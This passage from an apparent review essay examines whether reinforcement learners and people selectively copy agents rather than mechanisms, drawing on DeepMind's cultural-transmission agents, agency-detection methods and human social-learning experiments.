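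They explain this failure with a simpler case, in which a novice watches an expert open a door but earns no reward itself. Their learning method adjusts the network in proportion to the reward that follows the learner's own actions, so if the learner earns nothing in an episode, the adjustment is zero, however useful the demonstration was.

Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the network a second task, which was to predict the next image from the current image and the learner's action. The training loss is the average error over T steps:

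J = (1/T) Σ |s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}|

Here s_{t+1} is the image the learner sees next and ŝ_{t+1} is its prediction. An unfamiliar move by the expert now causes an error, so the network changes even without a reward. The learner received no labels for which parts of the image were agents. To predict the image, it had to learn how the expert moves, and it would have had to learn how a conveyor belt moves for the same reason.

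In most of the five training runs with this loss, the learners ended up doing better than the experts. They waited while an expert incurred the penalties of finding the right order, and then followed it. Learners with the same loss but no experts still stopped after one tile, so the demonstrations were essential. A loss for reconstructing the current image also helped, though less. Reconstruction does not require knowing how things move, so some of the benefit probably came from learning to represent the scene rather than from modelling the expert.

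Learners in both studies came to depend on their demonstrators. When Borsa and colleagues removed the teacher, their learner went only to goals it could already see, and otherwise waited in its starting room. They fixed this by hiding the teacher more and more often during training. Ndousse and colleagues saw learners stop exploring when no expert was present, and fixed this by leaving them alone in three-quarters of the episodes. A learner that had always relied on a rolling ball would probably wait for the ball too, so this dependence is not good evidence of a social attachment.

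### An agent trained to watch its partner

Google DeepMind built a more capable learner whose design comes closer to giving it an interest in other agents. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), an agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world with bumpy ground and obstacles. It earns a point for entering each coloured sphere in the right cyclic order and loses a point for entering a wrong one. The order changes from episode to episode. Five spheres allow 24 possible cycles, and the agent may follow the right one in either direction, so a random choice is right one time in 12. The researchers wanted an agent that could watch a route and then repeat it alone within the same episode, without further changes to its network.

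One ingredient was an attention loss, which penalized the network during training for errors in predicting its partner's position relative to its own. The earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), explains that the correct position came from a sensor whose readings were never given to the network as input. Agents trained without the attention loss scored zero and treated the partner as background noise.

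The designers chose this bias towards partners, but the network learns to predict only a position. The same loss, calculated from a trolley's position, would train the network to keep track of trolleys. The agent's range sensor also has a built-in distinction, since each ray returns the type of object it hits, and one of the types is "avatar", the body of a player. The agent might therefore follow an avatar and ignore a moving obstacle without having any notion of a goal.

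Training also used expert dropout, in which the expert had a small chance of disappearing or reappearing at each time step. In an average 1,800-step episode, it disappeared or reappeared between 2 and 40 times. While it was hidden, the agent could score well only by remembering the route. Agents trained with the expert always present learned to follow it but could not continue once it had gone.

Bhoopchand and colleagues measured the result with a score for cultural transmission:

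CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ (A_half − A_solo) / E

E is the expert's score. The three A terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. An agent that ignores the expert gets a CT score of about 0, one that follows perfectly but remembers nothing gets about 0.75, and one that follows perfectly and remembers gets about 1. Like the 40-point total effect in the lever example, CT compares having an expert with having none. It doesn't include a non-agent source, so even a perfect score can't show whether an agent copies selectively.

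Their test with paired opposite routes uses the same logic as the two-way lever. Both directions around the spheres earn the same reward, and the expert demonstrated one direction in one episode of each pair and the opposite direction in the other. Over 1,000 trials, every complete, correct cycle the agent made went in the direction it had been shown. This is strong evidence that the agent took the direction from the demonstration. It does not show whether the demonstration had to come from another agent, because an expert bot gave it in both episodes.

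The agent also kept following when the demonstration was wrong. In one example, a bot led it around the spheres in an incorrect order for half the episode and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating the incorrect route. In the 2022 version, another bot switched from a correct route to an incorrect one, and the agent kept following it. These are single episodes, so they do not show how often this happens. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute the behaviour to training in which the experts were nearly always right. They suggest training with unreliable experts, and with experts that have other goals, so that the agent learns when to copy.

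The 2022 version also describes the closest thing to a ghost control in this work. To test the agent on human demonstrations, a member of the team ran each course alone, and the researchers later replayed the recorded movements through an avatar, with collisions turned off so that the agent could not disturb the path. A person originally chose the route, but the replay observes nothing and pursues no goal, so it is a non-agent mechanism by the definition used here. The agent still reached a CT score of 0.85 on flat courses with four spheres. Evidently, the agent can learn from a demonstrator that is not responding to anything. But the researchers did not compare the replay with a live player following the same path, and the replayed avatar looked like any other player.

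Bhoopchand and colleagues also found a unit in the network's memory whose activity showed whether the expert was present. They say it captures the notion of agency, but they found it by training a classifier to distinguish episodes with an expert from those without one. A unit that responded to any avatar, including one that moved on a timer, would have passed the same test.

### When selectivity should pay

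A source is worth following only if it provides information that the learner lacks. The 2022 version of the DeepMind work proves this for a simple case, in which the learner sees the whole state, stores a separate value for each state, and earns rewards that the expert does not affect. The state then already contains everything relevant to reward, so the expert's behaviour makes no difference. Borsa and colleagues' learner was in a similar position when it could see the goal, and it gained nothing from the teacher.

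Following must also be better than acting alone. Ndousse and colleagues found that when wrong tiles carried no penalty, learners did not come to rely on experts. Bhoopchand and colleagues saw the same principle during a training run in a small, flat world. The agent learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to work out the order by trial and error. At that point its CT score fell back towards zero while its reward kept rising.

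A simple calculation makes the condition precise. Suppose that a source is right with probability p and that the learner alone is right with probability p₀. A right choice earns b and a wrong one costs c. Following then earns pb − (1 − p)c on average, and acting alone earns p₀b − (1 − p₀)c. The difference is

(p − p₀)(b + c)

Following pays exactly when p is greater than p₀. Higher stakes make the difference larger but never change which option is better. If the learner can also decline to choose and earn nothing, the source must be right more often than c/(b + c) as well. With the rewards in Goal Cycle, this threshold is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. A blind guess between the two remaining tiles is right half the time and loses a quarter of a point on average, which helps to explain why the solitary learners stopped after one tile. (A guess also reveals the order for the rest of the episode, which this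 calculation leaves out.)

The formula includes how reliable the source is, but not whether it is an agent. The following table applies the formula to invented figures for a learner that is right 60% of the time on its own.

| Agents right in training | Mechanisms right in training | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | Follow agents only |
| 90% | 90% | Follow both |
| 90% | 70% | Follow both, but prefer the agent if they disagree |
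| 50% | 90% | Follow mechanisms only |
| 50% | 50% | Follow neither |

When agents are right 90% of the time and mechanisms 50%, reward favours a learner that selectively copies agents. When both are right 90% of the time, reward does not favour distinguishing them, so the learner should copy anything that moves usefully. If mechanisms were right more often than agents, the learner could even come to copy mechanisms selectively.

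The reward for distinguishing agents from mechanisms may be small, however. Suppose that agents are right 90% of the time, mechanisms 50%, and the learner on its own 60%. If agents and mechanisms each give half of the demonstrations, a learner that follows everything is right 70% of the time, and one that follows only agents and otherwise relies on itself is right 75% of the time. If mechanisms give just one demonstration in ten, the difference shrinks from 5 points to 1, with 86% for the first learner and 87% for the second. A learner could easily miss such a small advantage, especially if agents and mechanisms are hard to tell apart.

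If mechanisms give no demonstrations, the advantage disappears. Reward then places no constraint on how the learner responds to a mechanism, and the response will depend on how much the mechanism resembles the sources the learner already follows. This was the case for the learners in all of these studies, because the only useful guides they met in training were experts.

This reasoning assumes that training finds the best policy, but Ndousse and colleagues' ordinary learners never followed experts even though following would have earned them more reward. A built-in bias such as the attention loss could also make a learner prefer agents even when they are no more reliable than mechanisms. A learner that does become selective will rely on whatever cue separates good guides from bad ones in training. In Goal Cycle, agents turn from red to blue as they earn rewards and back to red after a mistake,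 so a learner that relied on color might well follow a blue trolley. This example doesn't show whether a learner could use a better cue, such as the way agents move.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies, and apparently no other published experiment, gave a reinforcement learner the same demonstration from both an agent and a matched mechanism. DeepMind's world already has most of the parts needed for such an experiment, including two equally rewarding directions, a way to remove the demonstrator, and a way to replay a recorded path.

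The experimenter would record a live expert's route and replay it exactly for the mechanism, with the same body, speed, colour changes and timing. But if the network receives identical inputs in both conditions, it must behave identically, apart from any randomness in its choice of actions, so its selectivity would be zero by construction. This problem does not arise in the same form with animals.

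The learner therefore needs to find out what kind of source it is watching before the demonstration begins. For example, it could first watch each source meet an obstacle on the way to a sphere. The agent would go round the obstacle, while the mechanism would push against it until a timer changed the mechanism's direction. Both would then give identical demonstrations, so any difference in copying would have to come from the learner's memory of the earlier scene. This is the software equivalent of showing people the same animation after telling them different stories about where it came from.

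Training matters as much as the final test. One group of learners should train with agents that are right 90% of the time and mechanisms that are right 50% of the time, a second with both right 90% of the time, and a third with agents right 50% of the time and mechanisms right 90% of the time. Each group should see the same introductory scenes and equal numbers of demonstrations from the two sources. A fourth group should train with agents only, as existing learners have. Any attention loss, dropout or object labels such as "avatar" must apply to both sources or to neither, because otherwise the designers will have built in the preference they are trying to measure.

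In the test, each source would demonstrate one direction in half of the trials and the opposite direction in the other half, and then disappear. The copying rate would be the share of trials in which the learner's first complete cycle went in the demonstrated direction. Trials without a complete cycle should count as failures to copy, because otherwise a learner that ignored most demonstrations could still get a perfect score. In a third condition, with no demonstration, the same body would stay in view, standing still.

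The experiment would also need many separately trained learners. A thousand trials can precisely characterize one network, but another run of the same training may turn out quite differently. In Ndousse and colleagues' study, some runs reached expert level while others with the same settings learned nothing.

If selectivity comes only from reliability, it should be positive in the 90/50 group, close to zero in the 90/90 group and negative in the 50/90 group. A clearly positive result in the 90/90 group would suggest a preference for agents that reward does not explain. The calculation gives no prediction for the group trained only with agents.

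## How a learner could tell an agent from a mechanism

A learner can copy agents selectively only if it can recognise them. Agency detection is the task of working out which things in view are agents, and most attempts to automate it rely on movement. A learner that detects agents this way has to compare the explanation that the source chose its movements to reach a goal with the explanation that it produced them without one.

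### Two explanations of one path

Suppose that a marker on a grid can move up, down, left or right. A learner watches it take eight steps, seven of them towards a sphere on the right and one in another direction. According to the first explanation, the marker is a goal-seeker that takes the goalward step with probability 0.85 and each of the other three with probability 0.05. According to the second, it is a random walker that takes each step with probability 0.25. The probability of the whole path under each explanation is the product of its steps:

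Goal-seeker: 0.85⁷ × 0.05 ≈ 0.0160

Random walker: 0.25⁸ ≈ 0.0000153

Dividing the first number by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1,050 to 1 in favour of the goal-seeker. Each step toward the goal multiplies the ratio by 0.85/0.25 = 3.4, and the stray step multiplies it by 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

The odds that the marker is a goal-seeker depend on both this ratio and how common goal-seekers are. If one marker in 100 is a goal-seeker and the rest are random walkers, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the eight steps raise them to about 10.6 to 1, a probability of 91%. The calculation assumes that the learner knows where the goal is. If the goal is equally likely to lie in any of the four directions, the ratio falls to about 263 to 1.

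Orseau and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with more flexible explanations. They moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their "agent" explanations, the triangle's goal was one of the balloons. Their "device" explanations were rules that set the next move based on the last move and the contents of the cell ahead. Both kinds allowed for some mistakes, and the two started with equal odds.

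| Movement of the triangle | Favoured explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | over 100 million to 1 |
| Along the walls | Device | over 10 million to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route was still strong evidence of an agent, because no simple rule of this kind predicts such a long trip to a balloon. Neither kind of explanation predicted the random steps well, though the device explanations did slightly better.

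The result depends on which explanations the learner considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation fitted better when the learner considered only agents that kept a single goal, but the agent explanation fitted far better once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally.

### When a mechanism takes the same path

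The random walker was easy to rule out. Suppose instead that a motor pulls the marker to the sphere along a rail with a kink where the stray step occurred. The motor would produce the same eight steps.

If a learner knows nothing about rails and considers all 4⁸ = 65,536 possible eight-step rails equally likely, the probability of this one is 0.0000153, the same as for the random walker. The learner would then mistakenly favour the goal-seeker by 1,050 to 1. A better-informed learner knows that people lay rails to places they want to reach. If it expects rails to lead to spheres with about as many stray steps as a goal-seeker takes, the rail and goal-seeker explanations give the path the same probability, so the ratio is 1.

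The general rule is

P(agent | path) / P(mechanism | path) = [P(path | agent) / P(path | mechanism)] × [P(agent) / P(mechanism)]

When an agent and a mechanism are equally likely to produce each path, the fraction in the first square brackets is always 1, so the odds don't change however long the learner watches. A larger network would not help, because the path contains no information about its source. A learner that relies on movement alone will therefore copy the marker on the rail as readily as an agent. It may well prefer purposeful movement to aimless movement, but that preference does not make it selective for agents.

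The learner needs some other evidence, such as appearance. *Detecting agency from the biological motion* reports that people's brains responded more strongly to social interactions performed by real actors than to animated figures making identical movements. On a grid, the equivalent might be a marker's colour or shape. A label can also help. If labels are right nine times in ten for agents and mechanisms alike, an "agent" label multiplies the odds that the source is an agent by nine. Both kinds of evidence are easy to fake, and they are only useful if they have matched the true source in the past. Knowing the causal history is more direct. For example, the learner may have seen someone install the motor, or have a trustworthy record of which program moved the marker.

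The remaining kind of evidence is how the source responds when its situation changes. Suppose the experimenter moves the sphere to the opposite side of the grid. The goal-seeker steps towards the sphere's new position with probability 0.85, while the motor keeps heading for the old one. Even if the motor slips and steps the other way 5% of the time, each step towards the new position multiplies the odds that the source is an agent by 0.85/0.05 = 17, and two such steps multiply them by 289.

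In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. They criticise Orseau and colleagues' approach for considering only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

"Discovering Agents" uses as its main example a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. A mouse that wants cheese and a motor set to push right could therefore move identically. But if the cheese is moved so that it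 is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, the mouse will switch to the left while the motor keeps pushing right.

One change may not be enough to tell an agent from a mechanism. If the sphere contains a magnet, a steel ball will follow it to its new position without having a goal. Putting a wall between them would be more informative, because the magnet could not guide the ball around it. Even so, a programmer who knew every test in advance could write a rule to pass each one. Passing such tests can make it much more likely that an agent is present, but cannot prove it. The tests also require the learner to intervene, or to be watching when something changes.

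### Learning to notice agents

Several researchers have built learners that come to treat agents differently from other objects without being told which objects are agents. An early example is the learner in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020), which stood in the middle of a virtual room and could turn to watch one of four areas. In one version of the room, the areas contained a sphere that stayed still, one that moved back and forth, one that moved at random, and an "animate" display. The animate spheres variously approached objects, chased each other, hid when the learner looked at them, or copied another sphere's path. All the spheres were featureless, so the learner could distinguish them only by how they moved.

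The learner's reward was the improvement in its predictions:

reward = L(θ_old) − L(θ_new)

L is the prediction error, θ_new is the current prediction model, and θ_old is a slowly updated average of earlier versions. The still sphere and the one moving back and forth soon became fully predictable, so the learner gained nothing more from watching them. It gained nothing from the random sphere either, which never became predictable. The animate spheres were hard to predict but learnable, so the learner watched them more until its predictions became accurate. Learners rewarded for prediction error itself did much worse. In a room with three random spheres and one animate display, they watched the random spheres too much, whichever of the eight kinds of animate behaviour was displayed.

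Although Kim and colleagues described this as a simple form of attention to animate things, their experiment doesn't show that the learner detected agency. Every sphere followed a hard-coded script, and a complicated clockwork toy could have been just as difficult and learnable. The learner also received the spheres' positions directly and was told which spheres influenced each other. The experiment measured where the learner looked and didn't test what it copied.

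Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, used prediction error as the reward and found that their learners came to group together. They suggested that the learners did this because groupmates were the least predictable things in view. In the first experiment, the learners grew up together in an otherwise plain white chamber. Given what Kim and colleagues found, a randomly moving object might have attracted them just as strongly.

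Newer work tries to identify agents more explicitly. *Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference* (Muppidi, 2025) describes a model that uses video-game images to infer a hidden action behind each object's movement. The model assumes that physical objects follow fixed laws, while an agent's movement depends on actions chosen by an internal policy. In three games, it predicted agents' actions and goals better than the alternatives. It also correctly predicted that agents would take a more direct route once an obstacle was gone, which a motor on a rail would not do. But movement can have a hidden cause that is not a choice, such as gusts of wind that move a leaf but never appear in the image.

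*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) starts with unlabelled measurements instead of images. The method looks for a Markov blanket, a boundary that lets a system's internal variables and the outside world affect each other only through the system's inputs and outputs. It first discards variables that hardly change and groups the rest by how much information they share. It then checks whether each group's inside and outside are nearly independent once its inputs and outputs are known. If the check fails, it tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states.

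In simulations, the program merged agents into one when they interacted or shared resources. It would also treat separate solar panels that responded identically to sunlight as a single agent. Such a boundary is not enough to distinguish an agent from a mechanism, since a solar panel has inputs, outputs and internal states but no goal. Zarncke proposes a further step that infers goals from behaviour, but the program did not yet include it. The Foresight Institute's project page, *Gunnar Zarncke*, lists the work as continuing in 2026.

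### A learner's own decisions as a guide

*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) uses a trained agent as the model of what agents are like. The idea comes from simulation theory in psychology, which proposes that people understand others by using their own decision-making. If a system can predict something's movements by adjusting its own way of deciding, it has reason to treat that thing as an agent. The longer-term aim is a system that infers others' goals and takes them into account.

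The first step is to train an ordinary reinforcement learner, called the base agent. It has an encoder that turns an observation o into an internal state s, a transition model that predicts the next state after each action, a decoder that turns predicted states back into observations, and a value network that estimates how good each state is. Its training loss has three parts:

L_base = 0.0001 L_recon + 0.01 L_trans + L_Q

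L_recon is the error in reconstructing the next observation. L_trans is the mismatch between the predicted next state and the state encoded from the next observation. L_Q is the error in the estimated values, as in ordinary Q-learning.

The artificial empathy system starts with a copy of the trained encoder, transition model and value network. It then watches another agent, the expert, without being told the expert's actions or rewards. For each pair of consecutive observations, it encodes the first as the state that the supposed agent sees. It predicts where each possible action a_i would lead and uses the value network to estimate how good the results would be. It converts these values into probabilities P(a_i), with better actions more likely, and combines the predictions:

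p*(s_{t+1} | s_t, A) = Σ P(a_i) q′(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_i)

Here A is the assumption that an agent is acting, and q′ is the transition model. In the grid example, the goal-seeker's P(a_i) would be 0.85 for the goalward step and 0.05 for each of the others. The system then compares this prediction with the state p(s_{t+1} | o_{t+1}) that it encodes from the next observation. The mismatch between the two distributions, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the main part of its loss:

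L_AE = L_KL + 10 R_H + 100 R_p + 1000 R_q + 1000 R_Q

L_KL is this mismatch. R_H is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, so penalising it pushes the system towards a particular action. The other three terms penalise changes to the weights of the encoder, transition model and value network, which keeps the system close to the base agent while allowing it to adjust to the expert.

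Kuhn and colleagues tested this on a 15 by 15 grid with two games. An agent earned 1 point for each of three food items in the food game, or 1 point for reaching the lower-left edge in the edge game. In both games, it lost 0.01 points for every step. The system started with the weights of an agent trained on the food game and watched an expert play the edge game. A decoy marker moved randomly around the same grid.

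After watching, the system played the edge game using the values it had inferred. Averaged over five runs, it did far better than a random walker after 35 episodes and came close to the expert's performance. It had learned something useful about the expert's goal from observation alone, despite the decoy. Kuhn and colleagues interpret this as implicit agency detection, though the system never had to label either marker as the agent. They did not report a version that started with untrained weights, so it is unclear how much the food-game agent's experience helped.

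A random decoy also makes the test easier than it may seem. No model can predict a random walker's next step on an open grid more than 25% of the time, but a good model of the goal-seeker in the earlier example is right 85% of the time. A system that reduces its prediction error will learn mostly from the marker it can predict, whether or not that marker is an agent. If a motor had moved the expert's marker along the same paths, the system would have received the same training data and learned to imitate the motor.

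A useful intermediate test would be a decoy that is predictable but has no goal, such as a marker that circles a fixed loop. The system predicts movement towards more valuable states, and if value depends only on the marker's position, no set of values can explain endless circling. The marker would keep moving forward instead of turning back only if the cell ahead were always worth more than the cell just behind, and on a loop this would eventually require some cell to be worth more than itself. The system might therefore reject this decoy because it has no goal, not just because it is hard to predict. That would be better evidence of agency detection, but even a system that passed would still mistake a marker moving along a rail to the edge for an agent.

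### Hard cases

A replayed recording of an agent, such as the replayed avatar in DeepMind's tests, is a mechanism. Any test based on movement alone will classify it as an agent, because an agent originally made the movement. A learner can tell that it is a mechanism only by noticing that it doesn't respond or by knowing where it came from.

People can behave differently towards a live partner without consciously recognising one. *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?* (Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka, 2007) describes an experiment by Auvray and others in which pairs of blindfolded people moved cursors along a shared line. They felt a touch whenever their cursor met the partner, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that copied the partner's movements from a fixed distance away. They had to click when they thought they had met the partner, and about 70% of their clicks were correct.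 Yet they were about as likely to click when they met the shadow as when they met the partner. Most clicks were correct because two people who met would both keep turning back, while the shadow soon moved away with a partner who was still searching. *A Minimal Turing Test* describes a later version that used sounds instead of touch, and people again could not consciously distinguish the partner from the shadow.

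Di Paolo and colleagues used simulated evolution to produce agents that stayed near a live partner but moved away from a recording of that partner. The agents did not need a separate detector to tell the two apart. Small sensory errors disturbed the interaction, and a live partner's responses corrected for them. A recording could not respond, so the agent and the recording drifted apart. In a copying experiment, a learner could copy live agents more often just because it stays near them longer, so the experimenter should match how much of each demonstration the learner sees.

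**A scripted bot** may be an agent or a mechanism, depending on the script. A list of moves such as "up, up, left" is a mechanism. A script that finds the nearest sphere and plans a route around walls is an agent in the sense used here, because it chooses its actions based on a goal and what it observes. The wall-following rule that Orseau and colleagues tested falls between these, since it reacts to its surroundings but has no goal beyond them. Under Kenton and colleagues' stricter definition, the route-planning script would not count as an agent, because if someone reversed the controls, it would keep giving the old commands and move away from the sphere.

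A thermostat appears to pursue a goal because it turns on the heater when the room gets cold and responds to a new setting. But if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep turning the cooler on as the room got colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. They draw the same conclusion about most reinforcement learners whose training has ended. A network that can use its memory to adapt during an episode would be an exception. By this standard, many of the expert programs that other learners have copied were not agents. The simplest approach for a copying experiment is to leave thermostats out and state whether a trained network counts as an agent because of how it behaves now or because of how it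 was trained.

A remotely steered object, such as a toy car driven by a person, has no goal of its own, but the car and driver together do, and they will pass any test of response that the driver can see and react to. A learner that treats the moving car as a sign of an agent is therefore right, even if it is wrong about where the agent is. A hidden experimenter also moves the Slide-box door in a ghost control, but the door is still a reasonable non-agent display because it moves the same way whatever the animal does. If the experimenter began to react to the animal, the door would start to behave like an agent.

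An agent acting at random can be hard to recognise because its movement looks like a mechanism's. An animal might zigzag unpredictably to escape a predator. Its individual turns reveal no destination, but it would stop zigzagging once the predator had gone, so it is still an agent. A reinforcement learner that takes random steps while exploring is harder to classify. Its overall behaviour may serve a goal, but the random steps do not depend on that goal or on what it observes. An observer that sees only those steps cannot distinguish it from a random walker and has little reason to copy them.

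## How learners choose which agent to copy

A learner that can recognise agents must still choose which ones to copy. Most research on selective copying is about this choice, and its results are easy to mistake for evidence that learners prefer agents to mechanisms.

### Two separate preferences

Suppose that two learners each watch four demonstrators push the lever left. Without a demonstration, both push it left 20% of the time.

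| Demonstrator | Copying rate of learner A | Copying rate of learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent | 70% | 60% |
| Unreliable agent | 30% | 60% |
| Reliable mechanism | 70% | 20% |
| Unreliable mechanism | 30% | 20% |

Learner A copies the reliable agent 40 percentage points more often than the unreliable one. Its agent-selectivity is zero because it copies reliable and unreliable mechanisms at the same rates as the corresponding agents. Learner B has an agent-selectivity of 40 points but copies all agents equally often. Noble and Franks' contagion rule produces something like learner B, since it gave their agents the same chance of copying anyone present.

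People can behave somewhat like learner A. In *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, Cook, Swart and colleagues (2019) asked 102 people to choose repeatedly between a blue box and a green box, one of which was more likely to pay. Before each choice, a red frame appeared around one box as advice. The experimenters told half the people that the frame marked the most popular choice of earlier players, and the other half that it came from rigged roulette wheels. They told both groups that the advice would be more useful at some times than others, so neither label implied better advice.

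People chose the better box about 69% of the time, with no reliable difference between the groups. This is some evidence that they used advice equally well whether or not they thought it came from people. But they could also learn from the boxes' payouts, so the score doesn't measure how often they copied advice, and the study could have missed a modest preference for human advice.

### Success, when nobody can see the score

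A learner might choose an agent because it is successful, because it shares the learner's goals, or because it knows something useful. Sticklebacks and people both copy those they see earning the most, as Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas note in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023). But an agent can succeed at something that is no use to the learner. Suppose an agent shares the learner's goal with probability 0.5 and, if it does, knows how to reach that goal with probability 0.9. If we ignore lucky guesses, copying the agent works 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time. A learner that succeeds 60% of the time on its own should not copy this agent, even though the agent is an expert.

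Learners also often cannot see which agents are succeeding. In *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable*, Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues (2022) studied how people find successful players without seeing their scores. In the first experiment, 682 people played an online game alone or in groups of up to six. Each steered a small triangle in search of an invisible, slowly drifting circle that gave points. Players could see one another's movements but only their own rewards. They were not competing, because any number of players could earn points from the circle at once.

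A player who finds the circle has a reason to stop, so stopping is a clue to success. For example, suppose that players are in the circle 15% of the time, and that they stop 85% of the time when inside it and 5% of the time when outside. The probability that a stopped player is earning points is then

(0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) = 75%

Hawkins and colleagues simulated players who made this kind of inference, and others who copied someone at random or drifted towards the middle of the group. On a scale where 1 means being in the circle all the time, the simpler strategies averaged below 0.20 in groups of up to six. People scored 0.17 alone and 0.23 in groups of six, and only the inference model could match this. This is good evidence that people didn't copy indiscriminately. But a fixed rule of heading for anyone who has stopped would produce almost the same moves as the inference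 model.

The third experiment partly addressed this by changing the controls so that players could not stop. They had to spin in a tight circle to stay in a good spot, so spinning became the clue that a player had found one. Larger groups again scored higher. A rule about stopping could not explain this result, although players might have learned a rule about spinning from doing it themselves.

### The round without visible bots

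The second experiment was closer to a controlled demonstration. Twenty-eight people each played with four scripted bots, which either stopped when they entered a high-scoring region or copied other bots that had stopped. The bots ignored the participant, but they still count as agents because they sought rewards and responded to one another.

For most of each one-minute round, no location gave a reward. Twice per round, high-scoring regions appeared for about ten seconds on top of two of the bots. On one of these occasions, another region appeared under the participant, who then had no need to copy anyone. Hawkins and colleagues measured how close the participant's clicks were to the nearest stopped bot and the nearest moving bot. Participants favoured the stopped bots only when they weren't earning points themselves.

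Every participant also played a non-social round, in which the software simulated the bots and moved the rewards in the same way but didn't show the bots on the screen. Participants showed no reliable preference for clicking where stopped bots would have been, so the result in the visible round was probably not a side effect of where people like to click. However, the experiment had too few participants to compare the two rounds directly and reliably, and a reliable effect in only one round does not establish that the rounds differ.

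The non-social round is a no-demonstration condition with well-matched rewards. It is not a ghost control, because nothing on the screen moved in the bots' place. In the original lever example, it corresponds to the 20% baseline, not the 35% after watching the motor. Comparison with this round can show that seeing the bots mattered, but not that they had to be agents.

A ghost control would show four markers that move along the bots' paths and pause when the bots did. The experimenter would introduce the markers as drifting buoys. Participants would also need to know that a buoy's pause predicted reward as well as a bot's.

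### Agents that want the same thing

Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested whether people choose whom to imitate by comparing goals. Their 150 participants moved around a grid collecting coloured gems. Each participant had one of two reward functions, which set how many points each colour was worth. They first watched two scripted agents, one with the same reward function as theirs and one with the other. Fog then hid the gems, so participants could see only which way each agent went.

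In both foggy levels, 63 of the 72 people in this part of the experiment (87.5%) took a path more like that of the agent that shared their reward function. The analysis assigned every path to the agent it resembled more, so chance would be 50%. Someone who copied neither agent still counted as following one of them, so the figure doesn't measure how often people copied.

Participants may have copied like-minded agents because those agents seemed successful. An agent that collects the gems a participant values will look skilled as well as like-minded. The experimenters told participants that the agents were equally capable and differed only in their preferences, but they accept that a future experiment should separate the two explanations. One way would be to display each agent's own score, so that participants could see an agent with different preferences do well.

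The same 72 people then chose among new gems of unknown value, and between 69% and 76% still followed the agent that had shared their preferences. This result is relevant to agent-selectivity because an agent's tastes may carry over to new objects, and a trolley has no tastes. If a trolley on a track had led to valuable gems before, people would have reason to follow the same track again, but not to trust the trolley among unfamiliar gems. Taylor-Davies and colleagues did not include a trolley, so it remains unclear whether people would make this distinction.

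Another 78 people had to reason more indirectly. They watched two new agents, each of which matched the choices of one of the two original agents, and could then follow only the new ones. In the first test level, 52 people (67%) followed the new agent whose choices had matched those of their original ally. In the second, only 41 (53%) did, no better than chance. Some may have been curious about the gem they had passed up the first time.

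### What an agent knows, and whether watching is worth it

A learner can find out who is well informed just by tracking who has been right. In *Integration of social cues and individual experiences during instrumental avoidance learning*, Pärnamets and Olsson (2020) had people choose between options that might give them an electric shock while they saw a partner's face. Some partners looked towards the more harmful option, while others looked at one at random. The model that best explained people's choices learned how safe each option was and how reliable each partner was, then combined the two. It did not need to represent what a partner believed.

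*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people use theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want and believe, to predict what they would learn by watching someone. In the paper's Rational Mentalizing model, people watch only if the information is worth what they give up to get it.

The model was tested with a treasure hunt on a small grid. A coloured barrier blocks some of the chests, and the player needs an amulet of the same colour to pass. Only one wizard of that colour has the amulet. The player loses 3 points for taking a step, 5 for asking a wizard, and 1 for standing still to watch another character take a step. These other characters are scripted, and an "expert" among them knows which wizard to visit. The player doesn't know which chest the expert wants.

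The model considers every combination i of a goal and a belief that the character might have. It assumes that characters usually take efficient routes, and after each step it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability p_i of each combination. The expected cost of watching is

Q_obs = Σ p_i (c_obs T_i + C_i)

Here c_obs is the cost of watching one step, T_i is the number of steps the player would need to watch if combination i were true, and C_i is the cost of finishing the hunt afterwards. C_self is the cost of exploring without watching further. The model watches another step if Q_obs is less than C_self, and otherwise acts. If there are several characters, it watches the one with the lowest Q_obs.

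For example, suppose the nearer of two wizards is 2 steps away, the farther is 4 steps beyond it, and the chest is 3 steps from the farther one. In the model, an explorer visits every remaining wizard, so C_self is (6 + 5) + (12 + 5) + 9 = 37 points. Suppose three steps of watching would reveal which wizard the expert is heading for, and finishing the hunt would then use 26 points for the nearer wizard or 32 for the farther. If the two are equally likely, watching uses an average of 3 + 29 = 32 points in total, which is less than C_self, so it is worthwhile.

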